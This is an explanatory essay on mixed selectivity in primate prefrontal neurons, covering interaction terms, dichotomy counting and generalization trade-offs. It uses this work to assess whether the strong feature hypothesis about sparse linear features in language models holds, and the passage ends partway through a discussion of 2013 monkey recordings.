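# Mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons and the case for sparse linear features in artificial networks

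## What mixed selectivity is and which claim about artificial networks it bears on

A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several things in combination. For instance, the firing of a cell in a monkey's brain might depend both on the picture in front of the animal and on what the animal has to do with it. Neuroscientists have studied mixed selectivity most closely in the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that primates rely on for planning, following rules and switching between them. Much of the work on how language models compute has assumed that the activity inside a model breaks down into a very long list of simple elements, each standing for one thing, with only a few active at once. If the prefrontal cortex, the most flexible part of the brain, does not work like that, there may be some reason to doubt that artificial networks do. How much reason depends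 on what the neurons do and on which version of the assumption is meant.

### Measuring a neuron's tuning

A physiologist places an electrode near a neuron and counts its spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, while the animal performs a task. The task has variables, such as which object appears and which rule applies, and each combination of their values is a condition. Spike counts vary between trials of the same condition, so the physiologist repeats each condition many times and averages the counts. The neuron's tuning is the list of these averages, one per condition.

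Two objects and two tasks make four conditions. Here are invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for four neurons:

| Neuron | Object A, task 1 | Object A, task 2 | Object B, task 1 | Object B, task 2 | Interaction term for object A in task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure selectivity | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Linear mixed selectivity | 20 | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed selectivity (conjunction) | 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |
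| Nonlinear mixed selectivity (reversal) | 20 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 7 |

To get the last column, write the rate for object *o* in task *t* as

r(o, t) = m + a(o) + b(t) + c(o, t)

where m is the neuron's average over all conditions, a(o) is how far its average for that object departs from m, and b(t) is the same for the task. Whatever remains is c(o, t), the interaction term. The purely selective neuron has an object effect and nothing else. The linear mixed neuron has an average of 13; object A adds 4 and task 1 adds 3, which gives the observed 20 exactly. For the conjunction neuron the same sum is 9.5 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 16.5, and the neuron fires at 20, so 3.5 spikes per second belong to the combination and to neither variable alone. The reversal neuron is the odd one. It averages 13 for either object and 13 for either task, so an experimenter who looked at one variable at a time would find no tuning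 at all.

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, make the same distinction between the linear and nonlinear kinds, based on whether a neuron's activity can be written as a weighted sum of its responses to the separate variables. They also require that the variables be statistically independent and that the response to each combination be repeatable, so that noise doesn't count as mixing. With real data the interaction term is never exactly zero, so experimenters use a statistical test. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* identifies nonlinear mixed selectivity by a significant interaction in an analysis of variance, the standard method for splitting variation among several causes.

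An ordinary neuron can produce such a response. It adds up its inputs and fires once the total passes a threshold. If one input carries the object, another carries the task, and only the two together pass the threshold, the result is the conjunction neuron. Tye and colleagues point out that the relation between input current and firing rate is typically curved, and that this curvature is enough to produce the effect.

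The labels are less firm than the table suggests. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that some apparently pure cells may be mixed cells that nobody has tested with enough variables. They add that the label depends partly on which variables are chosen. Physiologists would call a cell selective for position, even though position has horizontal and vertical components, but would call a cell mixed if it combined position with context. The scale also matters, since a response that multiplies two effects has an interaction term in spikes per second but none on a logarithmic scale. So "pure" or "mixed" describes a neuron relative to the variables and scale used in one experiment, and the same problem will arise with the "features" of artificial networks.

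### How physiologists came to the subject

For decades, neuroscientists looked mainly for pure selectivity. Vaccari and colleagues link this to the neuron doctrine, which holds that the single cell is the functional unit of the nervous system, and to the search for each cell's receptive field, the feature of the world that activates it. That search was very successful in early visual cortex. In *Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind*, Miller and Fusi (2013) describe the traditional view that a neuron may take part in many behaviours but its activity always means one thing, such as leftward motion.

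Prefrontal cells were hard to describe this way. Miller and Fusi recall that for years experimenters had found large proportions of "weird" neurons that they could not tie to a single message, both in prefrontal cortex and in other areas central to cognition. For example, in the MIT thesis *Multi-item Memory in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, two monkeys learned to remember a sequence of two images across a short delay. During the delay, the activity of most recorded cells depended on both images, and a cell's responses to single images only partly predicted its response to a pair.

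Another problem was the number of neurons involved in a single task. Medical Xpress' *How the brain is flexible enough for a complex world* (2024) dates the idea of mixed selectivity to 2000, when the neuroscientists Earl Miller and John Duncan had to defend the finding that about 30% of prefrontal neurons seemed to take part while animals sorted images into categories. Sceptics scoffed at the suggestion that the brain would devote so many cells to one task. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, put the figure at about 40% of randomly sampled cells for demanding tasks. They point out that if each task took over its own cells, a monkey's brain would be full after two or three tasks. The obvious explanation is that tasks share cells.

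Duncan (2001), in *An adaptive coding model of neural function in prefrontal cortex*, turned this into a general principle by proposing that neurons across large regions of prefrontal cortex adapt their properties to carry just the information that matters for current concerns. If a neuron's response to objects changes with the task, object and task interact in that response, so adaptive coding will appear as nonlinear mixed selectivity when researchers record the same neuron in several tasks. Duncan's principle is the stronger of the two ideas because it also predicts which variables the neurons will carry. Both ideas met some resistance. One contributor to the 2024 review by Tye and colleagues recalls an accusation, made at a major meeting, of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

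All this made mixed cells tolerable but didn't show what they were good for. Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010) offered a theoretical answer in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*. They modelled a network that holds the current rule as a stable pattern of activity and switches to another pattern when certain events occur. They found that when the right response depends on context, the neurons must be selective for combinations of stimulus and inner state. Random connections can produce such neurons. On average the network needed only about three times as many randomly connected neurons as a purpose-built design, and the number grew in proportion to the number of events and states, provided that each neuron responded to a large share of the events. This condition makes the code dense, with many neurons active at a time, whereas the features that people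 look for in language models are supposed to be sparse.

The theory comes partly from work on artificial networks. Tye and colleagues think Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning machine called the perceptron, was probably the first to see that mixing is useful. His original design had a middle layer of units with random connections to the inputs. In 2013, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues applied the idea to recordings from prefrontal cortex in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, the paper that most later work cites.

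### Feature directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the insides of artificial networks have found units that resemble neurons with mixed selectivity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) begin *Toy Models of Superposition* by saying that it would be convenient if each unit of a network stood for one recognisable feature of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some units do, but this seems rare in large language models, where many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

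Their remedy is to stop looking at single units. The activity of a layer with n units is a list of n numbers, hence a point in an n-dimensional space, and a feature can correspond to a direction in that space which involves many units at once. If W₁, W₂ and so on are the directions, and x₁, x₂ and so on say how strongly each feature is present, the activity is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A network that represents features in this way has a linear representation. "Linear" describes only the step from features to activity. Elhage and colleagues note that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

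An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress artificial features through a narrower layer and then reconstruct them, with a final step that set negative values to zero. In one case, a network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but stored additional ones along overlapping directions when they were usually absent. Overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, but sparse features are seldom present together and the final step can remove small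 errors. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

Superposition would explain polysemantic units, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that feature directions at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic units when they are rotated away from the units' axes, even though the directions don't overlap.

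Nobody knows a trained network's directions beforehand, so researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the recorded activity of the first. It turns each activity pattern into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the pattern as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. The learned directions form a sparse dictionary, and Anthropic has trained dictionaries with as many as 34 million of them. Researchers read the passages of text on which a given coefficient is high and try to name the corresponding direction. A nameable direction is weaker evidence than it may seem. Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations.

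### Three claims that tend to travel together

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished several assumptions that he thought this line of research had conflated. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions. Smith thought the evidence for this was already considerable. The strong linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent all or the vast majority of their features this way. He considered it much more speculative, because any number of successful examples leaves open what the rest of the network is doing. The monosemanticity assumption is that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

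The last two are independent of each other. Smith's example is a loop counter, the variable that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. A network might well devote a direction to such a counter, but nobody could tell what the direction meant from the inputs that activate it. One would have to understand the procedure that uses the counter. Conversely, it is not clear that there is a stock of simple concepts for directions to represent. "Dog", for example, could be a simple concept or a compound of the breeds.

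The strong linear representation hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption together form what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, that a large enough catalogue of directions, each meaningful on its own, would completely describe the network. He was unsure how many researchers would defend this, but argued that some of their plans depend on it, particularly the proposal to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. He raised the possibility of tacit knowledge as an objection, taking the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, a chess program can move knights correctly because of many small dispositions in its circuitry, without any element that represents the rule.

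In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that a better title would have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong outright. He thought the view had been extremely widespread among interpretability researchers but had become much less so, and that sparse autoencoders were now mainly tools for exploration. He found it more defensible to claim that directions are the network's main internal format, whether or not they mean anything to us, though he doubted that too. It is still reasonable to ask whether evidence from the brain gives an independent reason to reject the strong feature hypothesis.

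### The argument from the brain

The case for thinking that it does runs roughly like this:

1. Prefrontal cortex computes flexibly: it can produce different responses to the same input as the task changes.
2. The code with which it does so relies on nonlinear mixtures of task variables.
3. A code that relies on nonlinear mixtures does not factor into parts that are each meaningful separately.
4. Artificial networks that behave flexibly face similar demands, and so are likely to arrive at a similar code.

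If these premises are true, the strong feature hypothesis is probably false of such networks. The conclusion can be no more than probable because the last premise is an analogy.

Smith's essay comes close to this when he asks whether we would expect every feature in a human's or an insect's mind to map onto a simple concept. If we would not expect it of humans or animals, he asks, "why should it be true for AI models?" His question rests on an intuition about minds, and he does not mention mixed selectivity or cite recordings from prefrontal cortex. The neuroscience could give that intuition some empirical content.

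The first of the four premises is the easiest to grant. Stokes, Buschman and Miller review the evidence in *Dynamic Coding for Flexible Cognitive Control* (2017). In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a person sorts cards by one rule, such as colour, and must switch to another when told that the sorting is now wrong. Patients with frontal damage often struggle with the switch and keep using the old rule. Lesions in monkeys confirm that the region is important for a similar task. Recordings also support the premise. In one experiment, a cue indicated which picture would be the target on that trial, and the same picture drove the prefrontal population towards a "go" or "no-go" state depending on the cue.

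The second premise is that the mixtures exist and that the computation relies on them. Neuroscientists now tend to treat their existence as settled, as *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* does in its introduction. Reliance is harder to establish, because a cell can have an interaction term that nothing downstream uses.

The third premise is where I would expect most of the disagreement to lie, if "meaningful parts" is taken seriously.

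Fusi and colleagues write that the activity of a single mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself", and that one can tell what it encodes only by looking at the other neurons. This does not contradict the strong feature hypothesis, which is about directions rather than single neurons. Recordings of single cells do not show that directions are meaningless too. Elhage and colleagues already accept that single units are often uninterpretable, and they describe the population codes of neuroscience as closely related to superposition.

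Mixed selectivity bears differently on each of Smith's claims. It is compatible with the weak linear representation hypothesis, because a population full of interaction terms can still have one direction for the object and another for the task. The strong linear representation hypothesis fails if the interaction terms have no directions of their own. If they do have directions, the strong hypothesis survives, but the monosemanticity assumption is then in question, because a direction could represent something intelligible, such as "object A in task 1", or an arbitrary blend of a dozen variables, which is not intelligible.

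A simple argument for the analogy with artificial networks is that their units also add up inputs and apply a nonlinear function to the total. Tye and colleagues remark that mixed selectivity is then almost unavoidable if the inputs carry different signals. But this argument, too, concerns only units. Two systems full of mixed units can still differ in how many variables they combine, how sparsely those variables occur, and whether training has given each variable a direction that the rest of the network can use.

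## Theory: what nonlinear mixing gives a linear readout, and what it costs

A cell that receives input from prefrontal cortex has access only to firing rates, so whether the cortex's computation relies on interaction terms depends on what such a cell could do without them. Fusi and colleagues compare the problem to vision, where the retina holds all the information needed to recognise an object, but in a form that only very elaborate circuits can use. They treat information as ready to use if a linear readout can extract it. A linear readout is a unit that computes a weighted sum of a population's activity and compares it with a threshold. This is a conservative choice because any single unit of an artificial network can perform this computation, and Tye and colleagues add that biological neurons are complex enough to do it too.

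Much of the theory depends on the choice of a linear readout. A readout with several layers could compute any combination of variables from purely selective cells, but the mixing would then happen downstream, in the readout itself.

### The exclusive-or problem

In the example with two objects and two tasks, suppose a monkey must press a lever for object A in task 1 and for object B in task 2, and otherwise hold still. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or (strictly, this is its negation, which is equally hard). The right response depends on the combination of object and task, and knowing only one of them gives no information about it.

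A linear readout cannot solve this problem from purely selective and linear mixed neurons, and the proof is short. In every such neuron the response is a sum of an object effect and a task effect, so

r(A, 1) + r(B, 2) = r(A, 2) + r(B, 1).

The linear mixed neuron in the table of invented firing rates, for instance, gives 20 + 6 = 14 + 12. The same equality holds for any weighted sum of these neurons. But to solve the problem, the readout's total must be above threshold in both conditions on the left and below it in both conditions on the right, which would make the two sides unequal. Adding more neurons of the same kinds therefore does not help.

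Geometrically, each condition is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the equation means that the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. A linear readout divides the space with a flat boundary, which meets the parallelogram's plane in a line. There are 2⁴ = 16 dichotomies, or ways to assign the four conditions to "fire" and "don't fire". A line can produce 14 of them: the two that give all four conditions the same answer, the eight that single out one corner, and the four that separate two neighbouring corners from the other two. The remaining two, exclusive-or and its negation, group diagonally opposite corners together.

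One extra neuron lets a linear readout separate the two lever conditions from the other two. Let x be 1 for object A and 0 for object B, let y be 1 for task 1 and 0 for task 2, and add a neuron whose rate follows the product xy. A readout that gives x and y weights of −1 and the product a weight of +2 gets a total of 0 in the lever conditions and −1 in the others, so a threshold of −0.5 separates them. Geometrically, the new neuron lifts one corner of the parallelogram out of the plane and turns it into a tetrahedron, whose corners a flat boundary can divide in all 16 possible ways. A linear mixed neuron would leave the figure flat. Tye and colleagues point out that replacing a pure cell with a linear mixed one only tilts it.

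Both variables could be read without error from the purely selective population, but one simple unit could not use them together in that format.

### Counting dichotomies

With three variables there are more ways to combine them, and the decomposition of a neuron's response grows accordingly. If each variable takes the values +1 and −1, one can write any response as

r = m + ax + by + cz + dxy + exz + fyz + gxyz.

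The first four terms are the mean m and the separate effects, and the other four are interactions. With eight coefficients for eight conditions, this form can fit any response pattern. In general, n variables with k values each make kⁿ conditions, so describing a neuron's responses takes kⁿ coefficients. The mean and the separate effects account for n(k − 1) + 1 of these, and the rest are interactions, which make up nearly all of the total when n is large.

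The average firing rates form a matrix F with one row per neuron and one column per condition. Its rank is the largest number of columns none of which is a weighted sum of the others. We add a row of ones to represent the readout's threshold and define the dimensionality D as the rank of the enlarged matrix. D is then one more than the number of axes needed to place the points, so it is 3 for the flat parallelogram and 4 for the tetrahedron. Without interaction terms, D can be at most n(k − 1) + 1. Fusi and colleagues give the same ceiling of 2k − 1 for two variables, but their general expression, nk − 1, is somewhat too high for more than two. With interaction terms, D can be as large as the number of conditions, provided that the neurons differ from one another, since a thousand copies of the same conjunction neuron add only one dimension.

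For binary variables the gap opens quickly:

| Binary variables | Conditions | Largest D without interaction terms | Dichotomies available without them | All dichotomies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 104 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 1,882 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 94,572 | 4,294,967,296 |

The share of dichotomies that a linear readout can make from separate effects falls from 88% with two variables to 41% with three, 3% with four and about 0.002% with five. A population with every interaction term makes all of them available, though most don't need the highest-order term. With three variables, the separate effects and pairwise interactions allow 254 of the 256 dichotomies without the triple interaction. In the other two, the answer flips whenever any single variable changes.

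A general formula comes from the information theorist Thomas Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. For p conditions with dimensionality D, the number of dichotomies that a linear readout can make is

C(p, D) = 2 × [ (p − 1 choose 0) + (p − 1 choose 1) + … + (p − 1 choose D − 1) ],

where "p − 1 choose i" is the number of ways to pick i things out of p − 1. For four conditions and D = 3 this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, as before.

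One can derive the formula by adding the points one at a time. Suppose a boundary divides p points and we add another. If the boundary can pass through the new point while keeping the others on their sides, then shifting it slightly either way gives two dichotomies of the larger set. Otherwise, the original dichotomy gives only one. A boundary that must pass through a given point has one fewer degree of freedom, so C(p, D − 1) of the original dichotomies give two. Hence C(p + 1, D) = C(p, D) + C(p, D − 1), and the formula follows.

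This argument requires the points to be in general position, which means that any D columns of the enlarged matrix are linearly independent. In a plane, no three points may lie on a line, and in ordinary space, no four may lie on a plane. Experimental conditions often violate this because they form a regular grid. With three binary variables and no interaction terms, for instance, the conditions are the corners of a box, and the four corners of each face lie on a plane. Cover's formula gives 128 for this case, but the true number is 104. For a regular design, the formula is therefore an upper limit.

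The upper limit can still be informative. Three variables with four values each make 64 conditions, and separate effects alone give D = 10. Cover's formula then allows at most about 56 billion dichotomies, or about three in every billion of all possible dichotomies.

There is also a simple lower limit, which explains the exponential growth. A linear readout can divide any D conditions with independent columns in all 2ᴰ ways, regardless of how the remaining conditions are classified, so the guaranteed minimum number of dichotomies doubles with every added dimension. If the points are in general position, half of all dichotomies become available once D reaches half the number of conditions.

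Nearly all dichotomies are arbitrary groupings that no animal will ever need. The number of dichotomies is a good measure of usefulness only if one cannot say beforehand which groupings will matter. In a world with regularities, most of the tasks an animal meets may be among the few that a linear readout can solve from separate effects alone. The maximum dimensionality, D, also depends on what one counts as distinct conditions. Fusi and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a monkey reaches towards 27 targets. If every three neighbouring directions evoke practically the same response, the largest possible dimensionality is about nine, whatever the number of neurons.

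Because of noise, averages over a limited number of trials are never exact. Small errors push the points out of their plane, so the measured F has the maximum possible rank even for purely selective cells. One remedy, which Rigotti, Barak and colleagues used on their monkey recordings in 2013, is to count only the dichotomies that a readout still gets right on trials left out of its training. Noise then matters only if it causes the readout to make errors, so large fluctuations along one direction are harmless if the conditions differ along another.

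### Interaction terms from random connections

Random wiring does surprisingly well at producing useful conjunctions, so a brain need not be wired for each one separately. Suppose that each of two objects and each of two tasks sends a unit an input current, and that the four currents are independent random draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. The unit fires if the current from the object and the current from the task add up to more than zero. Going through the possible orderings of the four currents shows that a third of such units behave the same way in every condition, a third follow the object alone or the task alone, and a third respond differently in one condition than in the other three.

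Units that single out one condition have an interaction term. None of them computes exclusive-or, but a linear readout that receives one of them along with the purely selective inputs can produce any of the 16 dichotomies. The probability that ten random units include at least one such unit is 98%.

These odds fit the modest, threefold increase in units that random wiring requires in the 2010 model of Rigotti and colleagues. They also help explain why that model relies on a dense code. If the threshold is so high that a unit fires in only one condition out of a hundred, at least 96% of the units will be silent in all four conditions and contribute nothing. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) studies random networks with feedback loops and points out that their current state holds traces of earlier inputs. These networks therefore mix present stimuli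 with past ones. An animal needs this mixing whenever something it saw a moment ago determines what it should do now.

Machine learning has long used the same approach. Tye and colleagues note that support vector machines, a standard classification method, are equivalent to a simple network with a very large middle layer that mixes its inputs nonlinearly. Insects may also use this approach. Fusi and colleagues cite an analysis of the fruit fly's smell system in which the wiring from one stage to the next, much larger stage looked consistent with random connections.

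The number of neurons needed depends on what the population is for. The proportional growth in the 2010 model applies to performing one particular task. Using a dedicated cell for every pairing would take many more neurons, since doubling both the events and the states quadruples the number of pairs. A population that is ready for every dichotomy must have D equal to the number of conditions, and D cannot exceed the number of neurons plus one. Thirty binary variables give 2^30 conditions, so such a population would need more than a billion neurons.

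Tye and colleagues conclude that no simple circuit can hold all mixtures of all variables at once. They propose that brain rhythms and chemical signals determine which variables are mixed at a given time. If they are right, a monkey's prefrontal cortex would show interactions mainly among the variables that matter at the moment, which is close to what Duncan's adaptive coding predicts.

Interactions among many variables may also be difficult to produce. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* (2025) models neurons whose dendrites, the branches that receive their inputs, respond in a strongly nonlinear way. In this model, random wiring supports selectivity for combinations of three or four inputs, far fewer than thirty. Given this limit and the number of neurons that a full set of interactions would require, a population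 rich in low-order interactions is more realistic.

### What mixing costs in generalization

To test cross-condition generalization, one trains a readout to tell object A from object B in task 1, then tests it in task 2. If object and task have only separate effects on the neurons, the difference between A and B is the same in both tasks, so the learned direction still works. (The threshold also carries over if the object and task directions are at right angles.) If the population instead has one neuron for each condition, the readout learns to weigh the neuron for "A in task 1" against the neuron for "B in task 1", and both are silent in task 2. This population allows every dichotomy, but the readout performs at chance in task 2.

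What happens between these extremes is more interesting. Let x and y be +1 or −1 again, and suppose that the population places each condition at the point

(ax, by, cxy)

along three perpendicular directions. Here a is the strength of the object effect, b that of the task effect and c that of the interaction. The best readout for exclusive-or has a gap of c on either side of its boundary. The best readout for the object, if it learns from task 1 alone, points along (a, 0, c). In task 2 the two objects then lie at a distance of

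(a² − c²) / √(a² + c²)

on either side of the boundary. Generalization thus succeeds if the object effect is stronger than the interaction, falls to chance if they are equally strong, and turns into systematic error if the interaction is stronger. The population with one neuron per condition is the case in which all three strengths are equal.

Let a = 2 and c = 1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. A linear readout then solves exclusive-or on 98% of trials, and the object readout transfers to the untrained task with 99.6% accuracy. So a population can have interaction terms, and even the greatest possible dimensionality, and still represent the object along a direction that works across tasks. This weakens the third premise of the argument from the brain, that if there are nonlinear mixtures, there are no separately meaningful parts. To defend that premise,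 one would have to show that the interactions are strong compared with the separate effects.

There is nevertheless a trade-off if total activity is limited, because a population that devotes more activity to c has less left for a and b. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) describes two models at opposite ends of this trade-off, for a task with colour and shape as its variables. In the first, neurons have random sensitivities to colour, shape and their exclusive-or combination, which makes conditions easy to discriminate but leads to poor generalization. In the second, neurons encode a small, structured selection of these variables, which makes conditions harder to discriminate but improves generalization.

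Low dimensionality also lets a readout learn from fewer examples. Fusi and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, one responding to sound at each ear, and a readout that must judge which sound is louder. The neurons' activity varies a great deal along a direction irrelevant to the answer. A readout trained on only six trials may fit some of this variation and learn a badly tilted boundary. If an earlier stage had kept only the difference between the two ears, the same six trials would have been enough. Fusi and colleagues think the brain has to both discard what is irrelevant and expand the dimensionality of what remains.

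### How sparse the mixed neurons should be

Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) examined a related trade-off in *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization–discrimination trade-off*. They use "generalization" more narrowly than above, to mean giving the same response to noisy versions of one condition. "Discrimination" means giving different responses to similar conditions. In their model, randomly connected threshold neurons mix two sources of information, each with several possible states, and a linear readout has to learn arbitrary labels for the combinations. Noise corrupts the sources before the neurons mix them.

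The mechanism shows up in a simple calculation. Take threshold units with random weights drawn from a bell curve, and compare two input patterns with a correlation of 0.5, as when two conditions share one of two variables, with two patterns that have a correlation of 0.9, as when noise has slightly altered a single condition. The correlations between the resulting patterns in the mixed layer are as follows:

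| Share of inputs to which a unit responds | Two conditions that share one variable (0.5 at the input) | Two noisy versions of one condition (0.9 at the input) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.54 |

The threshold makes all patterns less alike, especially when the units are sparser. This helps when conditions require different responses, but it hurts when the patterns are noisy versions of the same condition. Barak and colleagues found that the level of sparseness that best balances these effects depends on the task, but was close to 10% in all the realistic situations they analysed.

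The fruit fly seems to face the same problem. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (2024) reviews work on an insect brain region in which about 2,000 cells, called Kenyon cells, represent smells. With one cell per odour, the fly could encode at most 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever its cell failed to respond. The review adds that some overlap is useful because the fly should often treat similar mixtures of chemicals alike. It also cites modelling in which responses vary more from trial to trial when fewer than 10% of the cells are active. It concludes that the best balance may be a sparse code that stops well short of one cell per odour.

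This may not carry over to the strong feature hypothesis. Barak and colleagues consider how often a unit fires, but the sparse features that people look for in language models are directions, and a rarely used direction can involve units that are active most of the time.

### Precision and reliability

A readout that sorts conditions into two groups doesn't need to recover exact values, but when a readout does need them, mixing can make it much less precise. In *Neural population coding of multiple stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2015) studied how precisely each object can be recovered from a population that responds to several at once, where a neuron's response is a linear or nonlinear combination of its responses to the objects separately. Some common forms of mixing greatly reduced precision, usually by more than a large drop in firing rates or a large increase in noise did, and the loss grew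 with the number of objects.

An example with two neurons shows why. Let the first neuron's rate be s₁ + ws₂ and the second's ws₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the quantities to recover and both neurons are equally noisy. If w = 0, each neuron carries one quantity. If w = 0.9, the two neurons respond almost identically, so recovering s₁ depends on the small difference between them, and the variance of the estimate is about 50 times as large as without mixing. But if the second neuron's rate is s₂ − 0.9s₁ instead, the variance is about half what it is without mixing. So the harm comes from neurons that all mix in much the same way. In line with this, Orhan and Ma found that diversity in how neurons mix partly relieves the problem, as does a particular pattern of shared noise.

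This example has no interaction term. The drawback that Orhan and Ma describe therefore comes from blending signals and can affect linear mixed neurons as easily as nonlinear ones, so it is not a specific objection to nonlinear mixing.

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They considered stimuli with K features, such as colour and shape, that take n values each. In a code of order O, every combination of O feature values has its own neuron, which fires only for that combination. Order 1 is pure selectivity, while a neuron of order 2 might fire only for red squares.

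Three quantities describe such a code. The number of neurons is (K choose O) × nᴼ. The energy P, which is the sum of the squared firing rates, is (K choose O), because exactly one neuron is active for each choice of O features. The minimum distance Δ is the distance between the two activity patterns that are hardest to tell apart, and its square is 2 × (K − 1 choose O − 1). Noise has to cover half this distance before it can cause an error. Dividing the squared distance by the energy gives

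Δ² / P = 2O / K,

which rises steadily with the order of mixing. For the same energy, a more mixed code keeps its most similar patterns further apart. With six features of ten values each, the numbers are:

| Order of mixing | Neurons | Neurons active per stimulus | Δ² / P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.00 |

A modest increase in distance can prevent many errors because large random fluctuations are much rarer than small ones. Suppose that half the minimum distance in the purely selective code is three times the standard deviation of the noise. An ideal decoder will then get about 7% of stimuli wrong. If the neurons code for pairs of features instead, with the same total energy, it will get about 0.06% wrong, but this code needs 25 times as many neurons. Johnston and colleagues account separately for keeping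 cells alive whether or not they fire.

Stronger mixing also changes the kind of error the decoder makes. In the purely selective code, it usually gets only one feature wrong, such as mistaking a red square for a blue one. In the fully mixed code, all stimuli are equally far apart, so the decoder is equally likely to mistake a stimulus for any other, however different. If small mistakes matter little but large ones are dangerous, less mixing may be better even though it causes more mistakes overall.

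These models disagree partly because they add noise at different points. Johnston and colleagues add it after the neurons have combined the features, so the mixing works on exact values. Barak and colleagues add it before, and the threshold then amplifies it. The models also hold different quantities constant. Johnston and colleagues fix the energy and let the population grow, which favors high-order codes, whereas a comparison with a fixed number of neurons would not. Finally, the decoders have different tasks. Orhan and Ma decode the value of each object separately, Johnston and colleagues decode the identity of the whole stimulus, and Barak and colleagues decode an arbitrary label that a linear readout has learned from examples. The results therefore don't contradict each other, and whether mixing helps on balance depends on which of these situations the brain is in. Prefrontal cortex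 is probably in several of them.

Johnston and colleagues note that their fully mixed code looks extremely sparse, with one active neuron per stimulus, but that its reliability comes from its higher dimensionality rather than its sparseness. The activity patterns can be rotated so that nearly every neuron helps represent every stimulus, while all the distances between patterns stay the same. The tuning of single neurons is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of mixing.

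They also present evidence that the brain mixes features nonlinearly in cases where this doesn't help a linear readout. If so, reliability alone could explain the interaction terms. Finding them in a recording would then not be enough to show that an animal uses them for flexible behaviour. One would also need to know, at least, whether they weaken or disappear on trials where the animal makes a mistake.

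## The 2013 prefrontal recordings and what followed them

The theory predicts that a linear readout of prefrontal activity can make many more dichotomies than it could if each task variable affected firing separately. It also predicts that an animal that relies on the extra dichotomies will make mistakes when they are missing. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues tested both predictions on recordings that two of them, Warden and Miller, had made for an earlier study.

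### The task and the neurons

Two monkeys had to remember two objects and their order. A trial began when the monkey grasped a bar and fixed its gaze on the centre of a screen. It then saw one of four objects and, after a short delay, one of the remaining three. After a second delay, it was tested in one of two ways. In the recognition task, the monkey saw another sequence of two objects and had to release the bar if it matched the first. If it didn't match, the monkey had to hold on until a matching sequence appeared. In the recall task, the monkey saw three objects at once, including the two it had to remember, and had to look at those two in the right order. The task type changed every 100 to 150 trials.

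The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two task types made 24 conditions. The recordings covered 237 neurons in area 46, on the side of the prefrontal cortex. Most responded to at least one of the three variables at some point in the trial, and a large proportion had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to object C when it came first, more strongly in the recognition task. Another fired mainly when object A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only if object C had come first.

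In this design, the separate effects can contribute at most eight of the 24 possible dimensions: one for the mean, three for the first object, three for the second and one for the task type. The other 16 have to come from interaction terms. During the first delay, the monkey has seen only one object, so there are eight conditions, and the separate effects can contribute at most five dimensions.

### Decoding a variable from neurons that are not tuned to it

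Physiologists usually call a neuron selective for task type if its average activity over all recognition trials differs from its average over all recall trials. Rigotti and colleagues removed this difference from every neuron by adding noise that equalized the two averages but preserved the differences between individual conditions. They then tested whether a decoder could still identify the monkey's task from the activity of the whole population.

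With the original data, accuracy peaked near 100% for all three variables. After the removal, accuracy for task type was at chance early in the trial but climbed towards its original level as the monkey had more objects to remember. The first and second objects gave similar results, as did subtracting the separate effects instead of adding noise.

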